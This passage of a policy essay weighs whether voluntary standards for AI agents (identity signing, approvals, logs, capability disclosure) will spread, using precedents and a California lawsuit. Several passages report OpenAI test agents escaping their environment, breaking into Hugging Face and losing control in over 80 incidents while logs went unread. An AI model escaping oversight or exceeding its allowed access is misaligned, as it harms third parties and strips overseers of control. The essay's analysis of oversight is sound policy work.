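
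### Capability disclosure has the least work behind it

Capability disclosure has the least developed standards of the four measures. It isn't among NIST's five areas of interest, and none of the IETF proposals described here would define what a developer must publish about its agent. The A2A agent card has a standard format, but it covers little of what a buyer needs to know. The engineering body IEEE published a general standard on the transparency of autonomous systems in 2021, before today's agents existed.

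One likely reason is that the other measures suit the organisations that write internet standards. Two engineers can agree on the format of a token and test whether their programs accept it. To standardise a disclosure, they would have to agree on which tests an agent should take, how many forged invoices make a fair sample, and when a change to the model makes the results out of date. Answering those questions requires people who test AI systems, and few such people attend meetings about login protocols.

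In a first version, a standards body could set only the headings of a one-page disclosure and leave the choice of tests for later.

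## Will companies follow a standard that no law requires?

Even if a standards body agreed on a one-page disclosure, no law would require the purchasing agent's vendor to fill it in. In most cases, the law also doesn't require operators to sign their agents' web requests or send log receipts to an outsider. Companies have adopted some voluntary standards almost universally and ignored others for decades, and the reasons help predict whether they will adopt the four measures.

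### The arguments for and against

Supporters say voluntary standards are faster than laws. Engineers can revise a specification in months, whereas the EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024 and its logging duties won't apply until December 2027. Supporters also expect a better technical fit, because companies can try several designs before one is written into law. A protocol also works the same way in every country, so a German firm's agent could order from a Korean shop without the two countries first agreeing on legislation.

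These reasons are fairly sound, although the long wait for NIST's practice guide shows that voluntary work can be slow too. But they show only that companies could adopt good standards early. The argument also needs companies to do so, and here critics disagree:

1. Careless and hostile operators cause most of the harm.
2. Those operators are the least likely to join, since a standard costs money and exposes what they do.
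3. A voluntary standard has no effect on anyone who stays out.
4. Voluntary standards therefore mostly bind companies that would have behaved well anyway.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI scored highest in the study of voluntary commitments described below and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also published a lot about the incident, so other companies may have had similar ones that nobody knows about. The third premise is false if banks, shops or insurers treat outsiders worse than members. The main dispute is about whether they do, and four precedents help to settle it.

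### Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

Website owners have used the robots.txt file since 1994, and it carries no penalty for bots that ignore it.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the robots.txt file on a busy university website every two weeks and measured how bots responded. Compliance was 62% when the file set a 30-second wait between pages, 31% when it restricted most bots to one section of the site, and 26% when it banned them entirely. Part of that decline is misleading, because many bots were already waiting 30 seconds between pages before the request.

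Operators' promises were a useful but unreliable guide to whether their bots complied. The study lists 18 bots whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt. Eleven of them, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, complied with the total ban more than 90% of the time, but six complied less than 5% of the time. Of the five bots whose operators had made no such promise, none complied more than 38% of the time. Some of the violations may have come from impostors using a well-known bot's name, and signed requests would help to rule this out.

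ChatGPT-User, the bot most relevant to AI agents, loads a page when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. In Kim and colleagues' test in early 2025, it fully obeyed the total ban. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the promise to follow robots.txt from its description of this bot, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026). OpenAI now says the rules may not apply because a user started the request. Google and Perplexity take a similar position on their own user-triggered bots, while Anthropic says all its bots follow robots.txt.

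PPC Land also reports measurements by TollBit, a company that sells tools for controlling and charging bots. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of identified page-fetching agents reached pages that European sites had put off limits. ChatGPT-User reached pages on nearly half of the sites that had specifically banned it. A year earlier, TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt, about four times the previous share. The 13.26% and 15% figures don't show a trend, because the first is a share of requests and the second is a share of agents.

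Bots complied when their operators were identifiable, had made a public promise and lost little by keeping it. A training crawler loses little data by skipping one website, but an assistant that skips the page its user asked about has failed at its job. A purchasing agent would be in the same position as the assistant.

### Did AI companies keep their promises to the White House?

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no questions and scores each company on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

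Which promises companies kept matters more than the average score. All sixteen reported what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a capability report is also advertising. Eleven scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. This protection is expensive, and customers can't see it.

Companies did much better at labelling AI-generated images and audio. The eight whose models produce them averaged 84%, and many followed a shared technical standard called C2PA. Six of the eight sat on C2PA's steering committee.

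The scores measure public evidence, so a company could have kept a promise without saying so. Few companies would describe their defences against theft in detail, for instance. The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Companies that signed in the first round scored 69% on average and those in the second 45%, but the early signers may already have been more careful.

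Wang and colleagues blame some of the gaps on vague wording. For example, the companies promised to "empower" their safety teams, but it was unclear exactly what would fulfill that promise. A promise to sign every web request with a published key would be much easier to check.

### Why shops bought chip readers

Before October 2015, the bank that issued a US payment card usually bore the loss when a thief used a counterfeit copy in a shop. The card networks then changed their rules so that the loss moved to the shop's side if the card had a chip and the shop could only read the magnetic stripe. No US law required chip readers, and a shop could keep its old magnetic-stripe reader if it accepted the risk.

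Visa counted about 392,000 US merchant locations that took chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million by mid-2019. At merchants that had upgraded, the value of counterfeit fraud fell by 87% between September 2015 and March 2019. Fuel stations, where new readers were especially expensive, didn't face the change at the pump until 2021.

Shops complied because the card networks made whoever hadn't upgraded pay for the fraud, and could impose that rule through the contracts every shop already had for taking cards. But chips protected only purchases made in person. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Thieves might similarly switch from targeting agents that need a mandate to targeting websites that still accept a password.

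### Why companies began to authenticate their email

Anyone can fake the sender's address on an email, just as anyone can give a bot a false name. Engineers addressed this long ago with digital signatures and lists of approved mail servers. A further standard, DMARC, ties those checks to the address the reader sees and lets a domain's owner tell mail providers what to do with messages that fail. DMARC has existed since 2012, but many companies did not adopt it.

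In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use three existing email authentication standards: SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Gmail defines bulk senders as those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to its users. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion messages, in 2024. The standards had not changed, but a shop that ignored them could now find that its emails no longer reached its customers.

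The senders did what the providers checked and often no more. DMARC lets a domain owner ask providers to reject messages that fail its checks, send them to the spam folder or do nothing. Gmail accepts "do nothing", so a company can meet the requirement without stopping anyone from impersonating it. Spammers can also authenticate mail from domains they own, just as a dishonest operator can sign requests under Web Bot Auth.

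### Who could put pressure on agent operators?

The large mail providers succeeded because senders needed them. Cloudflare has a similar position on the web, since more than a fifth of all domains use its network. PPC Land reports that since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has blocked agents by default from pages with advertisements on domains that newly join its network. Its "verified" label now only makes a bot eligible for admission, and the site's owner decides whether to admit agents at all. Operators have a reason to keep verified status, because losing it would hurt them across the whole network, but a well-behaved agent that identifies itself may still be blocked.

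Since 4 March 2026, Amazon's agreement with sellers has required their AI agents to identify themselves at all times and to stop when Amazon asks, according to *Why We Need 'Know Your Agent' Standards Now* (Tome, 2026). A seller who depends on Amazon will probably obey, but the rule doesn't cover a shopper's assistant such as Perplexity's Comet.

Card networks could use liability rules to encourage adoption, as they did with chip cards. A network could rule that a shop must bear the loss from a disputed order if it accepted the order from an agent without a signed mandate, and that the agent's operator must bear it if the operator signed the mandate without the customer's approval. Shops would soon ask for mandates, and operators would be careful about signing them. But card rules don't cover bank transfers, so they wouldn't have helped with the €4,800 invoice, and they don't cover an agent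 that leaks a patient's records.

Large buyers can refuse to purchase an agent that lacks certain controls. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says that companies increasingly ask for MCP support when they invite bids, mainly so that they can change vendors later. Buyers have an equally good self-interested reason to demand a usable log. But many organisations don't yet check their own agents. In a survey by the software company Gravitee, which the article cites, only 14.4% said their agents go live with full security approval. A small firm that buys one purchasing agent can't dictate terms, so it depends on larger customers to demand the right controls.

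Insurers that cover companies against hacking already commonly ask whether staff need a second step to log in. They could also ask whether an agent has its own credentials and a spending limit enforced by code, and charge more if it doesn't. To set a fair price, they would need to know how much those controls reduce losses, and few agents have a long enough claims history to show that.

Certification would help buyers who can't run tests themselves. An auditor could attack the purchasing agent with forged invoices and certify the result, and the insurer could rely on the certificate. AIUC, a US company, has sold a combination of a standard, an audit and insurance for AI agents since 2025. But the company being audited usually pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. A certificate can also be out of date as soon as the operator changes the model.

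Courts may also push companies to follow voluntary standards. A National Law Review article predicts that lawyers will cite NIST's guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done, making voluntary advice "effectively mandatory". Something similar happened with NIST's general framework for AI risk, which came out in January 2023 and within 18 months had appeared in executive orders, state laws and federal purchasing requirements. The article predicts that NIST's work on agents will appear in contracts and lawsuits by 2027, which looks optimistic because NIST has yet to finish any requirements for agent identity. Lawsuits are also too expensive for small losses, so few firms would sue two software companies over €4,800.

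### The safe-harbour proposal

A good log can help the other side in a lawsuit. If the payment company keeps a complete record showing that its agent paid on a shared password, that record is the best evidence against it. Companies therefore have a reason to keep poor records, which may make them harder to sue.

A safe harbour is meant to reverse that incentive. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, describes proposals to reduce liability for companies that log and disclose what their agents do. It suggests lower fines or legal protection for companies that meet standards for identifiers, monitoring and tamper-evident logs.

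In the invoice case, the payment company could publish its agent's limits and register its log entries with an outsider. When the owner complained, the company would hand over the full record of the job, and a court would check that the record was complete and had been registered on time. If so, the company would owe less or escape a fine. If entries were missing, it would get no protection.

Since 2018, an Ohio law has let companies that followed a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, use that as a defence when people sue them over stolen data.

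The main objection is that logging a harmful action doesn't make it less harmful. OpenAI had detailed records of the Hugging Face attack while it was happening, but its staff weren't reading them. A safe harbour that required only logs would have protected OpenAI for storing transcripts. It would have been harder to qualify for, but more useful, if it had also required somebody to review alerts and pause a suspicious agent within a set time.

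If the law reduces what the payment company owes, the owner may never recover the full €4,800, even though the owner had no say in how the company's agent worked. A fairer law would reduce fines and extra damages but not the victim's compensation. However, it would give companies less reason to follow the standard, since compensation is the larger risk for many operators.

### The case for compulsory registration

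A safe harbour can influence only companies that worry about being sued. A fraudster behind a shell company doesn't, and a careless start-up may have no money to pay a judgment.

*AI Agents* (2025), from the US advocacy group Center for AI Policy, proposes a compulsory alternative called an "Autonomy Passport". Before releasing an agent that can handle money, control devices or run code, a company would have to enter it in a federal register, stating what the agent can do, where it may operate, how the company tested it and whom to contact in an emergency. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, could quickly suspend a dangerous agent. A qualified person would have to approve actions that could endanger life, move large sums or alter critical infrastructure.

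The register would therefore require capability disclosure for all these agents and human approval for a few of their actions. It would help people who never chose to deal with an agent. For example, a supplier's clerk who gets a strange email could look up who is responsible without having a contract with anyone.

Most hostile operators would not voluntarily register their agents, but a register lets others refuse unregistered agents, as mail providers refuse unauthenticated mail. For that to work, an agent must be able to prove that it is the one in the register, so registration also depends on signed requests or something similar.

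The proposal's threshold is a bigger problem, because running code has become an ordinary feature of agents since the proposal was written in May 2025. Taken literally, the rule would cover the purchasing agent, every programming assistant and many private experiments. Each would need a new entry whenever a model change made its test results outdated. A US register would also have little power over operators abroad, and the argument for international standards is strongest in their case. A narrower register, limited to agents that move large sums or control critical equipment, would be easier to keep accurate.

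### What EU law already requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this requirement to agents that make bookings, write emails or buy things. According to the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting.

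The purchasing agent's emails to suppliers should therefore carry a clear AI label and name the firm. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". A vendor that can't predict whether the agent will interact with people should design it to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Calls between agents are exempt if no person is meant to see the result. The law also exempts cases where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI.

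The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Article 50 itself refers only to telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. The duty to name the principal comes from the Commission's reading, which an operator could challenge. Breaking Article 50 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

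The European Commission lets companies choose the method, which leaves room for voluntary standards. It suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could hold signed statements of an agent's identity and permissions. The Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) also presents a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content as a simple way to show compliance with the law. A company that doesn't sign the code must show its compliance in some other way.

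Logging duties will come later and cover fewer agents. The Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and companies must keep those logs for at least six months. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the dates after this summer's postponement:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
| --- | --- |
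| Uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or judging who gets credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |

Ordering office supplies isn't on the list, so these rules wouldn't require the purchasing agent's actions to be logged even in 2028. The six-month minimum is also shorter than the 13-month limit for disputing a payment.

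### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad, long-standing kinds of law, one against unfair or deceptive business practices and one against public nuisances. It doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking a technical standard for agents.

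The complaint alleges that OpenAI built and tested dangerous models without "the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect the public. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped that environment. If a court agrees, it may have to decide how closely a company must watch its agents and how fast it must react, and no logging standard has settled either question.

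OpenAI had told the public that it tested models in secure environments under close monitoring. The state's other main allegation is that this misled people because OpenAI didn't follow its own policies. A voluntary promise can therefore become enforceable once a company publishes it. That should make published commitments more reliable, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise publishing fewer.

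Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, voluntary disclosure left out about two-thirds of the cases.

OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. US courts haven't always accepted common practice as an excuse. In 1932, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tugs carried them. That case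 concerned different law, so it is only a rough guide.

The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants court orders that change how OpenAI operates. Such an order could specify safeguards that other companies would then copy. A settlement might specify the same safeguards, but it would not include a ruling on what the law requires.

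The case concerns a developer's own experiments, so it may have little bearing on a company that only sells a purchasing agent. For that company, it would be most relevant to whether a business that has logs must also read them.

### Which measures can spread without a law?

In the precedents, companies complied when refusing cost them more than joining, or when joining cost them almost nothing. The four measures differ a lot in this respect, and two of them need to be split:

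| Measure | Who bears the cost | Who benefits most | Who could insist on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh approval of payments | Users, in delays, and operators | Whoever pays for fraud | Banks and card networks |
| Fresh approval of other actions | Users, in delays, and operators | People whose data or property is at risk | Large customers |
| Proof of an agent's identity | Operators, who may also be shut out | Websites and banks | Websites, their security providers and banks |
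| A log for the operator's own use | Operators | Operators | Nobody needs to |
| A log that outsiders can check | Operators, who may be creating evidence against themselves | Customers, other companies and courts | Large customers and insurers |
| Capability disclosure | Developers, who may lose sales | Buyers, and strangers the agent contacts | Large customers |

Companies are most likely to follow a standard for approving payments, because banks and card networks control access to the money and can set rules for everyone who uses it. Banks have less reason to be strict where customers bear most of the losses, as they do for transfer fraud in Europe. Changing who bears the losses there could matter more than improving the protocol.

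Identity verification should spread too, though unevenly. Signing takes an operator little effort, and companies have good reasons to identify the agents on their own systems. On the open web, operators will sign if it gets their agents into sites, so a shop that wants honest identification should reward it with, for example, faster access or fewer puzzles.

Operators already log what they need to find faults, and will continue to. They have little reason to pay for records that an outsider can check and a court can use against them. A few large customers may get such logs by contract. Everyone else will probably get them only if the law requires the logs or gives operators who keep them a safe harbour.

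Capability disclosure is the least likely of these standards to spread voluntarily. All sixteen companies in Wang and colleagues' study reported what their models could do, so developers will readily publish their agents' strengths. But the first developer to disclose failures, such as missed invoices or jobs that continue after someone presses stop, loses sales. Large customers could demand this information for themselves, but the supplier's clerk has no contract with the developer and nothing to bargain with. Requiring a short disclosure for agents that can spend money or change other people's records would solve that problem while leaving engineers free to decide how the agents should work.
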